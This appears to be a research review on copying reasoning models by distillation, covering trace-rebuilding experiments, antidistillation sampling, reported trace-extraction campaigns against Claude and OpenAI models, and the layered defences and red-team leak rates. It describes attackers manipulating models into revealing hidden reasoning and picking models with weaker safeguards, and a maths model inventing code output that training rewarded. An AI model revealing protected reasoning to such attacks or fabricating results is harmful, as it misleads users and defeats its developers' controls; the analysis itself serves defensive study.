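| Qwen2.5 (3) | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemma (2) | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |

The sequence gave all five student models their best average scores. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, it raised Llama's and Gemma's scores by more than six points but the Qwen models' by 1.3 points or less. A developer starting from a Qwen model would therefore have had little reason to copy another model.

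Reinforcement learning alone also beat distillation alone in seven of the eight models compared. The exception was a Qwen model specialised in maths, which tended to write Python code and then make up the code's output. Reinforcement learning strengthened this habit because the made-up outputs were often right. Distillation removed it because the teacher never solved problems that way.

### How distillation helps the next stage

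To see why the sequence works, Javaheri and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. The table shows two invented students, each facing one easy problem and one hard one.

| | Chance of solving the easy problem | Chance of solving the hard problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@10 |
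|---|---|---|---|---|
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| After distillation | 50% | 10% | 30% | 83% |

The first student is more accurate, but ten attempts barely help because it never solves the hard problem. In ten attempts, the second has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of solving the hard problem at least once and almost always solves the easy one. It's also the better candidate for further reinforcement learning, which can only reward solutions the student sometimes finds.

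The real students showed the same pattern. Distillation raised pass@k more than reinforcement learning did at large k, but reinforcement learning raised accuracy more. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each question and calculated pass@k for k up to 128.

They explain the difference by what each kind of training penalises. In distillation, the loss is very large when the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher wrote. So the student learns to keep giving some probability to many approaches, including some it can't carry out reliably. In reinforcement learning, any correct solution earns the reward, so a student can rely on the one method it does well and lose the others.

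A high pass@k doesn't always mean that a model can reason its way to the answer. A student model with a 1% chance of guessing a numerical answer has a 72% chance of getting it at least once in 128 tries, so its pass@128 is 72%. This is much less of a problem in exploit writing, because a guess almost never produces a working attack. Pass@k is also closer to what an attacker cares about, because an attacker can try many versions on a private copy of the software and keep one that works. The ExploitBench study credits a flag if any of three runs earned it, which is a pass@3 score.

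### Rebuilt traces against full traces

For the main comparison, Javaheri and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher because they could read everything it wrote. The student was the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained one copy on the teacher's full traces and another on rebuilt traces, then trained both further with reinforcement learning. They later gave both copies a second round of distillation and reinforcement learning on harder questions.

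| Training | School problems | Competition problems (average of two tests) | All three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.7 | 16.1 | 24.3 |
| Full traces, before reinforcement learning | 33.4 | 13.1 | 19.8 |
| Rebuilt traces, before reinforcement learning | 24.0 | 10.4 | 14.9 |
| Full traces, after reinforcement learning | 48.7 | 21.5 | 30.5 |
| Rebuilt traces, after reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 21.8 | 26.7 |
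| Full traces, after a second round | 48.4 | 24.3 | 32.3 |
| Rebuilt traces, after a second round | 49.0 | 22.1 | 31.0 |

Right after distillation, the student trained on full traces led the other student by 2.7 points on competition problems, which would have made hiding the traces look worthwhile. After reinforcement learning, that lead was gone, and both students were more than five points ahead of the one that had learned nothing from the teacher.

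On the school problems, however, the student with rebuilt traces was 12 points behind the full-trace student after the first round, and 4 points behind the one without a teacher. Javaheri and colleagues leave these problems out of their main comparison because someone copying a model would mostly want help with problems that are hard for the student. That is reasonable, but it affects the result a lot. Rebuilt traces gave all the benefit of full ones on competition problems, but only 39% of it (2.4 of a possible 6.2 points) across all three tests.

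After the second round, the gap on school problems was gone, but a gap of 2.2 points had appeared on competition problems. The researchers suggest that full and rebuilt traces may differ in ways that show only with more training. The gap could also be due to chance. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the second-round gap was 1.8 points, less than the standard error of about 2.5 points for the difference between two scores near 20%.

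The researchers then used three commercial models as teachers: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They also had full traces from Claude and GPT-5 mini, and the rebuilt traces again worked about as well as the full ones after reinforcement learning. They reported their results to all three companies, which approved publication.

The students trained on full commercial traces averaged 29.1% with Claude as the teacher and 28.8% with GPT-5 mini, both slightly below the 30.5% that the same student reached with the much weaker Qwen teacher. A student this small apparently can't use much of what a stronger teacher's traces contain, so it might do equally well whether it trains on full or rebuilt traces, even if a larger student would not. Small choices in the training format also affected the results, and one of them changed the full-trace students' final scores by two to three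 points.

Two further tests help explain where the benefit came from. Training on traces produced in the same way but without the teacher's summaries gave no gain after reinforcement learning, so the useful information must have come from the teacher. Training on raw summaries of the Qwen teacher's traces improved the student at first, but after reinforcement learning it was no better than the student that had learned nothing from the teacher.

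Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, also found that visible outputs can be enough to pass on much of a model's reasoning skill when its traces are hidden. But they did no reinforcement learning and saw smaller gains on code than on maths.

### Altering the text instead of hiding it

A company could also show its traces but make them bad training material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed a way to do this while the teacher writes. Antidistillation sampling raises the probability of tokens that would harm a student that trained on them:

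new probability ∝ p(token) × e^(λΔ)

Here p is the teacher's own probability for the token, and λ sets the strength of the change. Δ estimates how much training on that token would raise a student's loss on a chosen task, such as maths. The company doesn't know which student a copier will use, so it makes the estimate with two copies of a stand-in model, one altered to be slightly worse at the task. Δ is larger for tokens that are more probable under the worse copy than under the other.

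Suppose the teacher gives two sensible words probabilities of 60% and 39.9%, and a wrong word 0.1%. If the second word and the wrong word would both harm a student, the method might double their weights. After rescaling to total 100%, the probabilities are about 43%, 57% and 0.1%. The teacher is now more likely to write the second word than the first, but still almost never writes the wrong one. Many such changes add up over a long trace.

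In tests right after distillation, Savani and colleagues made a student model perform worse than if it had never seen the teacher's traces, while the teacher still got 70% of its maths problems right. Simply making the teacher's word choice more random harmed the student as much only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

Other researchers have found weaknesses even without reinforcement learning. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* reports that basic clean-up of the altered text significantly raised the student's accuracy. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) notes that the method can leave meaningless fragments or mixed languages in a trace even when the final answer is correct, so measuring only the teacher's accuracy underestimates the harm to customers.

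Javaheri and colleagues tested the method on a Qwen student with half a billion weights, at strengths that cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. They then tested the two milder strengths on Llama. The scores are averages over the three maths tests.

| Teacher's text | Qwen, after distillation | Qwen, after reinforcement learning | Llama, after distillation | Llama, after reinforcement learning |
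|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.3 | – | 24.3 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Altered, teacher loses 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Altered, teacher loses 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Altered, teacher loses 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

For Qwen, the two milder settings lowered the student's score after distillation, but reinforcement learning erased the loss. Unaltered traces had left Qwen only 0.3 points ahead of reinforcement learning alone (first row of the table), so the defence had almost no benefit to remove. This weakens the researchers' claim that the defence breaks.

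Llama is a better test because training on unaltered traces raised its score by 3.6 points. The defence still worked after reinforcement learning, and the Llama students trained on altered text did worse than the one without a teacher. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the method can sometimes work, but suspect that these students did worse because their teacher was worse.

Their objection about lost performance is stronger. They think customers wouldn't accept even a 10% loss in the teacher's performance, and settings weak enough to keep the loss below 10% had no noticeable effect on Llama right after distillation. The evidence therefore better supports calling the defence impractical than calling it broken.

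### Why OpenAI got a different result

Both Javaheri and colleagues and OpenAI found that full traces beat raw summaries after reinforcement learning. The two studies differ over what a developer could gain by working on the summaries first, and 日本時事新聞 describes no student model trained on reworked summaries in OpenAI's experiment. OpenAI's reported leads of 9.8 and 7.8 points therefore measure the uplift from traces over unmodified summaries. A developer who rebuilt traces from the summaries might close some of that gap.

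The subject could also matter. In the maths experiments, Claude's median trace was 175 tokens long, and only 430 even at the highest reasoning setting. A summary can keep almost everything important in a text that short. A trace from a long hacking task could contain many failed attempts, and if the summary leaves them out, rebuilding the trace would mean inventing them.

Javaheri and colleagues expect their result to extend to longer tasks, partly because a model working as an agent shows a final answer and intermediate outputs, which may include the code it writes and the commands it runs. In Lù and Reddy's web experiment, however, a student learned much less from the teacher's actions alone than from the actions and the reasoning before them.

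The students may also have differed greatly in size. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how large its students were, and those in the maths study that had both kinds of training had at most 3 billion weights. Boizard and colleagues found that larger students gained more from traces. The maths result also depends heavily on a single model. Qwen students had the same final scores whether they learned from full traces, rebuilt traces or no traces. The researchers suspect this is because Qwen models can improve during reinforcement learning even when the rewards are meaningless. Two other small models were too weak to be useful.

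Token budgets may explain part of the difference. The maths study limited its students to 2,048 tokens per answer, while OpenAI's full-trace student was still behind on exploit writing at about 16,000. OpenAI's counts are weighted, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but the maths study tested much shorter reasoning.

A side experiment suggests how much this can matter. Javaheri and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on traces from Qwen3-14B, a newer model that can reason at length, and the student's average score fell from 70.0% to 54.4%. They don't explain the fall. The student may have learned to write long traces and then run out of space on the harder problems, where its scores fell most.

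The effect of more reinforcement learning is unclear. In both studies, the gap sometimes shrank and sometimes grew with further training, so neither supports a simple rule that more reinforcement learning makes full traces worthless.

The difference between raw and rebuilt summaries is the best-supported explanation, because the maths researchers found it while holding everything else fixed. Token budgets are the next best supported, because OpenAI's own ranking changed with them. Subject and student size may also matter, but neither study varied them in a way that could show this.

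### An experiment to separate the explanations

In the further tests it plans, OpenAI could include a student trained on traces rebuilt from its own summaries. This student would start from the same model as the others and take the same cyber tests. If it matched the student trained on full traces, hiding the traces would offer little protection against a well-prepared developer. If it scored no better than the student trained on summaries, the full traces would contain something useful that summaries lose.

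Outside researchers could run a fuller version with a downloadable teacher model, whose traces anyone can read. They would train student models of two sizes on maths and on security exercises. For each combination of size and subject, they would train five students, one with nothing from the teacher and the others with answers, raw summaries, rebuilt traces or full traces. That makes 20 students, or 60 if each is trained three times. The researchers would then train every student with reinforcement learning and test it at several points during that training, with both small and large token budgets.

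The most informative result would be the gap between students trained on full traces and those trained on rebuilt ones.

| Possible explanation | What the gap would look like |
|---|---|
| OpenAI used raw summaries | Small in both subjects, with the raw-summary students well behind |
| Cyber differs from maths | Large in cyber only |
| Larger students use traces better | Large for the bigger students only |
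| Long traces need room to pay off | Large at big token budgets only |
| OpenAI did too little reinforcement learning | Shrinks steadily as training continues |

More than one explanation could be right. For instance, a gap might appear only when large student models attempt cyber tasks with large budgets, so the researchers would need to test the factors in combination.

Showing that two students are equally good takes more data than showing that one is better. If both solve about 35% of tasks, researchers would need about 1,900 tasks to be 95% confident that the true difference is less than three percentage points, assuming the two sets of results are independent. That is more than five times as many tasks as SEC-bench Pro has. Giving both students the same tasks would reduce the number needed, but a small test that finds no significant gap would still be weak evidence that the students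 are equally good.

### What hiding traces still achieves

Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models and only maths. They didn't try their method on the companies' most capable models, partly for safety reasons and partly because they lacked the computing power to train larger student models. They argue that summaries reveal information whatever the size of the model, but accept that nobody has shown whether the information differs in kind for larger ones. They also didn't optimise their method, so a determined developer might do better.

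Even if rebuilt traces work as well in the end, hiding the originals makes copying more expensive. The copier has to process the summaries and then pay for reinforcement learning, which the researchers describe as the most computationally demanding stage after a model's initial training. Stopping after distillation would leave the copier with a weaker model, since the student trained on rebuilt traces scored 14.9% at that point and the student trained on full traces scored 19.8%. The extra cost matters less to a large AI company, because the processing is cheap and the company would do the reinforcement learning anyway. Hiding traces therefore probably hinders small groups more than the rival laboratories that companies most often accuse of copying.

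Companies could make hidden traces harder to rebuild by removing more from their summaries and answers, but legitimate users would lose the same information. A mathematician who asks for a proof, for example, needs its steps as much as someone collecting training data does.

Hiding traces is more useful for keeping secrets than for stopping someone from training a model. Javaheri and colleagues accept that summaries can keep memorised passwords and access keys out of view. Rebuilding a trace weakens the protection against training, but the rebuilt trace only has to be good training material and needn't match what the teacher model wrote. It therefore can't reliably restore a password or a hazardous detail that is missing from both the summary and the answer.

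## Has anyone gained restricted capabilities from traces in practice?

Nobody has publicly shown that a person or a model gained a restricted capability from hidden traces. American AI companies have reported large campaigns to collect traces, including some that succeeded and one in which a Chinese rival specifically sought cyber skills. The reports are good evidence of demand for traces, but none includes a figure for how much a model improved by training on the traces.

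### The first reports

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of adversarial distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

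According to Anthropic, all three campaigns targeted Claude's skill at programming, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. A model can learn much of this from ordinary answers, but two of the companies also wanted reasoning text. DeepSeek asked Claude for step-by-step explanations to train on, which may differ from Claude's hidden traces. Moonshot later tried to extract and rebuild the traces themselves. Anthropic didn't report how many Moonshot obtained.

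The same month, Google reported that more than 100,000 prompts had been sent to Gemini in what CNAS describes as a campaign to extract reasoning. Google didn't name anyone, but according to The Decoder it pointed to companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge.

CNAS argues that the Chinese companies collected enough text to matter. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million Claude exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. By another estimate, DeepSeek-R1's entire set of fine-tuning examples contained about 6.4 billion. CNAS concludes that the total would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three companies, but a third of the total is only 8 to 21 times as large as R1's set. The companies' shares were also very unequal, and DeepSeek had less than 1% of the exchanges. If those were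 of average length, it collected roughly 1 to 4 billion tokens, less than R1's set.

The amount of trace data is a poor guide to how much a model gains from it. In the maths experiments, Li, Cao and colleagues greatly improved a student model with about 17,000 well-chosen examples.

### The attempts on OpenAI's models

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' traces. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing hidden reasoning as visible text, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

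*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed a low level of activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the extraction pattern, or about four per user. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI fully disrupted the operation.

These figures count attempts, so they don't show how many traces the operators got. Some attempts probably worked, since OpenAI had to fix a bug that made the method possible. If most did, the operators could have collected nearly as many traces in two days as Li, Cao and colleagues used for training. Nothing in Johnson's account suggests that the operators were interested in restricted subjects.

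### A much larger count in September

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese companies of further campaigns. The table compares its figures with those from February. All the figures are minimums.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
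| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | – |
| SenseTime | – | No figure | – |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Its operators wanted traces from two Claude Opus models, mainly on programming and long tasks. Anthropic says Alibaba used the material to help train three versions of its Qwen models.

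The totals overstate how much new training material the companies obtained. In most of Zhipu's exchanges, Claude tidied up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, so part of their traffic was ordinary customer work, although Moonshot saved at least some of the replies for training.

Unlike OpenAI's figures, this report includes confirmed successes. One company sent more than 12,000 test requests to find methods that would make Claude reveal its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company then ran a larger campaign using the methods that worked. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also recovered full traces despite its protections. If Anthropic's account is right, some rivals have almost certainly trained on real hidden traces.

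### The rival that wanted cyber skills

Zhipu's campaign is the known case that comes closest to an attempt to copy a restricted capability. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu turned public records of software flaws into capture-the-flag challenges, then collected solutions from the top model of another American company, which Anthropic doesn't name. Zhipu used Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade those solutions.

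Zhipu had first tried to use Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards on cyber requests made the results worse. Its employees chose the other two models because they thought those models' safeguards were weaker. By this account, Zhipu gave up on Fable because of its safeguards on the task itself, not because its traces were hidden. Anthropic has an interest in presenting Fable's safeguards as effective, but it also admitted that Zhipu preferred an older Anthropic model because that model's safeguards were weaker.

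The report doesn't say how many solutions Zhipu collected or whether they included full traces. A working solution to a security challenge can be useful training material without any trace, because a program can check that it works. Grading answers doesn't require the grader's trace either. Even if Zhipu gained a lot of cyber skill this way, hiding traces might not have prevented it.

For most of the criminals and spies in the same report, using Claude itself was simpler than collecting its traces. One attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. Someone who can get a model to do the work has little reason to collect its traces, so the traces matter more to companies that want their own model.

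### Who was responsible

In February, Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attributions. It cited matching internet addresses, technical details of the requests and shared infrastructure, and said that other companies had seen some of the same actors. For Moonshot, it also cited details in the requests that matched the public profiles of senior staff. The description is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check it without the underlying records.

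Resellers make it harder to tell which company sent a request. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so Chinese customers often go through services that resell access from large pools of accounts. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Investigators therefore can't identify a company by the account and have to rely on what the requests contain.

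OpenAI gave less detail. It said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, and that it was unclear whether the rest was connected. Johnson points out that OpenAI's post offered no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot. OpenAI told him it was withholding further information for security reasons. This is plausible, because publishing how it identified the operators would help others avoid detection, but it means readers have to trust a claim made by one of Moonshot's competitors.

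The sharpest dispute concerned Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using large-scale distillation to copy Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). China rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*).

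On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim about Fable 5 in advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and describe distillation as the core of how these companies develop AI. However, Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's campaign mentions only Anthropic's Opus models, not Fable 5.

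There are other reasons to treat the advisory with caution. It lists Claude 3.7 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but Claude 3.7 came out a month after R1, so it could have contributed only to later versions. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable OpenAI model whose traces were never hidden. Some of the advisory's evidence also comes from the companies, so it is not fully independent confirmation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes the advisory's claim that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, a claim Anthropic had already published in February.

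The agencies said the campaigns "likely" had the Chinese government's awareness. SecureWorld observes that they presented no direct evidence that the state directed them.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a common, neutral technique.

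Responding to an earlier accusation, DeepSeek said that it had trained its V3 model on naturally occurring web data and had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. That response covers only V3 and OpenAI's data, so it doesn't address the later claims about Claude's traces.

Chinese companies probably collected a great deal of text from American models, since Anthropic and OpenAI both reported this from their own records. The claims about which text was used to train which model are weaker, because they depend on what happened inside the accused companies.

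### Why a rival's scores don't reveal the gain

In April 2026, Kratsios said that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But a model's score doesn't show how its developer achieved it. A company that trains on a rival's traces is also doing its own research, buying chips, collecting other data and running more reinforcement learning, so its next model will improve for all of these reasons.

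The pattern of strengths and weaknesses doesn't settle the question either. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this if science and programming skills are easier to copy, but developers may also have chosen to spend limited resources on the skills that customers pay for.

A direct measurement would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied text. CNAS says analysts have neither the starting model nor the data, and that training runs large enough to isolate the effect would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The experiment would still measure only the total gain from distillation, not uplift from the trace.

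CNAS also makes the indirect argument that companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't keep investing in distillation if it didn't benefit them. This is reasonable evidence that distillation as a whole is worthwhile, but weaker evidence that traces are, because the same companies also used Claude to grade answers, clean data and write training tasks. Collecting traces may also be so cheap, especially with stolen payment cards, that even a small gain would justify it.

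Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which Zhipu's GLM 5.3 used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to write working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Zhipu had collected cyber solutions from American models shortly before GLM 5.3 came out, so those solutions may have taught it this skill.

But GLM 5.3's predecessor, GLM 5.2, already matched Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of 70 cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and GLM 5.2 in June. Zhipu released GLM 5.2 before or around the time of the cyber campaign that Anthropic describes, so its strength could have come from earlier undetected distillation, Zhipu's own research or both. Zhipu could also have improved GLM 5.3 through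 reinforcement learning on the challenges it built for the campaign, without using another model's solutions. Measuring how much the copied text contributed would require comparing GLM 5.3 with a version trained without it.

Anthropic says its research found that distillation from a leading model can help another model acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If true, this would confirm that hiding only hazardous passages isn't enough. But Anthropic published no scores, baseline or description of the tests. The result may also come partly from the leading model's answers rather than its traces, since Kaunismaa and colleagues measured substantial uplift in restricted chemistry from a teacher model that wrote no traces.

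### How much time protection could buy

On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, had put the gap at four to seven months for models released earlier in 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimates come from different groups, so the gap didn't necessarily widen.

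If these gaps persist, the cyber skills of today's best closed models will be available to anyone by the middle of 2027. Protecting traces could delay this but probably not prevent it, since rivals also do their own research and can learn from the closed models' answers. The benefit of protection is therefore best measured in months of delay.

Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, on its combined index of many tests. For general capability, that is roughly 2 points a month. If training on full traces raised a rival's score by 2 points more than training on answers and summaries, fully protecting the traces would delay the rival by about a month. An extra half point would mean a delay of about a week. Nobody has measured the actual extra gain, and the rate for cyber skills could be different.

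The six-to-seven-month gap doesn't give that figure, because companies were hiding their traces during that period but, by Anthropic's account, rivals still obtained some of them. The gap might have been shorter with no protection or longer with complete protection, but the size of either difference depends on the same unknown gain.

Even a delay of a month or two could still help in cyber security, because defenders with the strongest models could use that time to find and repair flaws before attackers have a model of similar skill. The benefit depends on how quickly the repairs reach users. GLM 5.3's Firefox attacks, for example, worked on flaws for which developers had published fixes but not yet shipped them. Extra time is less useful for weapons work, where there may be no equivalent of a software update.

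## How are traces protected, and how well do the protections work in tests?

OpenAI and Anthropic use several layers of protection for traces, and both report that far less reasoning now leaks. In OpenAI's tests, automated attackers extracted traces in up to 54% of attacks on GPT-6 Astra, but in less than 1% of attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic says the amount of data harvested from Claude has fallen by around 90 to 99%.

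These figures measure how often traces leak. To know how much copying it has prevented, a company also needs to test how much the leaked traces improve a student model trained on them.

### The layers of protection

The first protection is to give customers only a summary of the trace, so that anyone who wants the trace itself has to extract it. But a model working as an agent also writes remarks between its actions, such as what it found in a file and what it will try next. These remarks, which Anthropic calls connector text, can contain some of the same reasoning as the trace. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrites connector text of 50 to 500 tokens as a shorter paraphrase, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of Anthropic's report on the dangers of its models. At the time, this apparently applied only to Claude Fable 5.

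Companies also train the main model to keep its reasoning private. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI uses attacks that have worked as examples to teach its models to recognise and refuse attempts to get the trace. The models still have to answer ordinary requests for an explanation. A pupil who asks why the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21, for example, needs the method, and the model can give it without revealing the approaches it abandoned.

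Filters catch some of what this training misses. One checks requests for extraction attempts, and another checks the model's output for leaked reasoning. When a model runs a search or a program, the tool often belongs to the customer, who can read whatever the model sends it. O'Shei notes that OpenAI's output filter also scans this text before it reaches the customer.

Another protection ties each trace to the conversation that produced it. Developers' software sends requests to a model through an interface called an API. With each new message, the software sends back the conversation so far, including earlier traces in an encrypted form that the developer can't read. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company now checks whether each trace comes with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the request fails. OpenAI's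 GPT-6.2 models instead discard all reasoning that follows the change.

Anthropic applies this check to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation from them.

Both companies also stop older models with weaker protections from reading newer models' traces. On several recent models, Anthropic lets only the account that created a trace, or one linked to it, use the trace again. This restriction makes harvested conversations less useful after a ban and protects private information in the trace when someone shares a transcript.

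A company can go further and stop its best model from answering requests on a whole subject. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic as saying that when a filter links a request to Claude Fable with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user is told. This withholds Fable's answer as well as its trace, which limits what both readers and student models can get. But it also denies the best model to people who defend networks, and it doesn't protect traces from permitted maths and programming work, which may teach a student model useful habits.

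The remaining layer detects groups of linked accounts. Tens of thousands of nearly identical requests for careful data analysis from hundreds of accounts are suspicious, even if each request looks ordinary on its own. In February, Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It also found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

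OpenAI closes linked accounts together, thousands to tens of thousands a week according to webindia123. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning get lower usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its filters block. Closing an account also stops its owner from collecting answers and summaries, which protections for the trace alone can't do.

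### How often traces leak

OpenAI used six AI models as attackers. Each saw only what an outside customer would see, and changed its approach based on the target's responses. 日本時事新聞 gives the average success rates.

| Reasoning the attackers wanted | GPT-6 Astra, launch defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 270-fold |
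| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 25-fold |

The fall is larger for earlier requests, probably because tying traces to their conversations protects only reasoning carried over from earlier turns. But the two columns differ in the model and its defences, so the table can't show how much any one layer contributed. OpenAI could find out by repeating the test with one layer switched off at a time. It has begun adding some of the new defences to GPT-6 Astra, and testing that version would separate the effect of those defences from that of the newer model.

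The average success rate across the six attackers can be much lower than the strongest attacker's. If all six made the same number of attempts and only one succeeded, that attacker's success rate against GPT-6.2 Astra would be six times the average, or 1.2% for earlier requests and 5.4% for the current one.

This matters because real attackers drop methods that fail. The company that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, for example, built its larger campaign on the methods that worked, so its success rate would then have been much higher than during testing. OpenAI's figures are therefore a better measure of how hard it is to find a working method than of how many traces an attacker could collect after finding one. OpenAI advises other developers to record successful attacks and retry them whenever the defences change, to check whether an old weakness has returned.

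Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is 10 to 100 times lower than before. This figure is an estimate of how much text people actually obtained, whereas OpenAI's is the share of test attacks that worked.

Real traffic is a better guide than a simulation to what attackers are doing, but the amount of extraction detected can fall for several reasons. Distillers may fail more often, lose their accounts or move to another company's model. Anthropic warns that they will choose less protected models if other developers don't act. The company can also count only the extraction it detects, so its figure would leave out a successful new method until someone noticed it.

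According to 日本時事新聞, the reduction applies to Anthropic's own platform. Customers can also use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic reported in February that resellers spread their traffic across outside cloud services. Some of the reduction could therefore reflect traffic moving to another platform.

Anthropic calls its evidence early, and the range of 90% to 99% is wide. If distillers had been getting a million traces a month, a 90% reduction would leave them 100,000, ten times as many as a 99% reduction would.

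### What a leak is worth

Section 5.1.1 of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report defines a successful distillation attack partly by how useful the leaked text is. According to ai.rud.is, an attack counts as successful only if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them produces a real improvement on agentic tests of coding, offensive cyber skills or biology. In agentic tests, the model takes a series of actions to complete a task.

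By this definition, collecting 50,000 transcripts isn't a successful attack if training on them doesn't improve the student model. Using a trace to exploit a software flaw doesn't count either, because the definition covers only training.

Anthropic tested its defences, which were summaries of the traces and paraphrases of the connector text, by fine-tuning base models on transcripts from real use. A base model has learned from a large amount of text but hasn't yet been trained as an assistant. The defences clearly reduced uplift on the coding and cyber tests, but the biology results were mixed.

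One possible explanation is that a paraphrase preserves facts better than it preserves the order of attempts and corrections. Biology tests may depend more on facts, while coding and cyber tests reward the habits that student models learn from the structure of a trace. ai.rud.is gives no scores, so readers can't judge how large the reductions or how mixed the biology results were.

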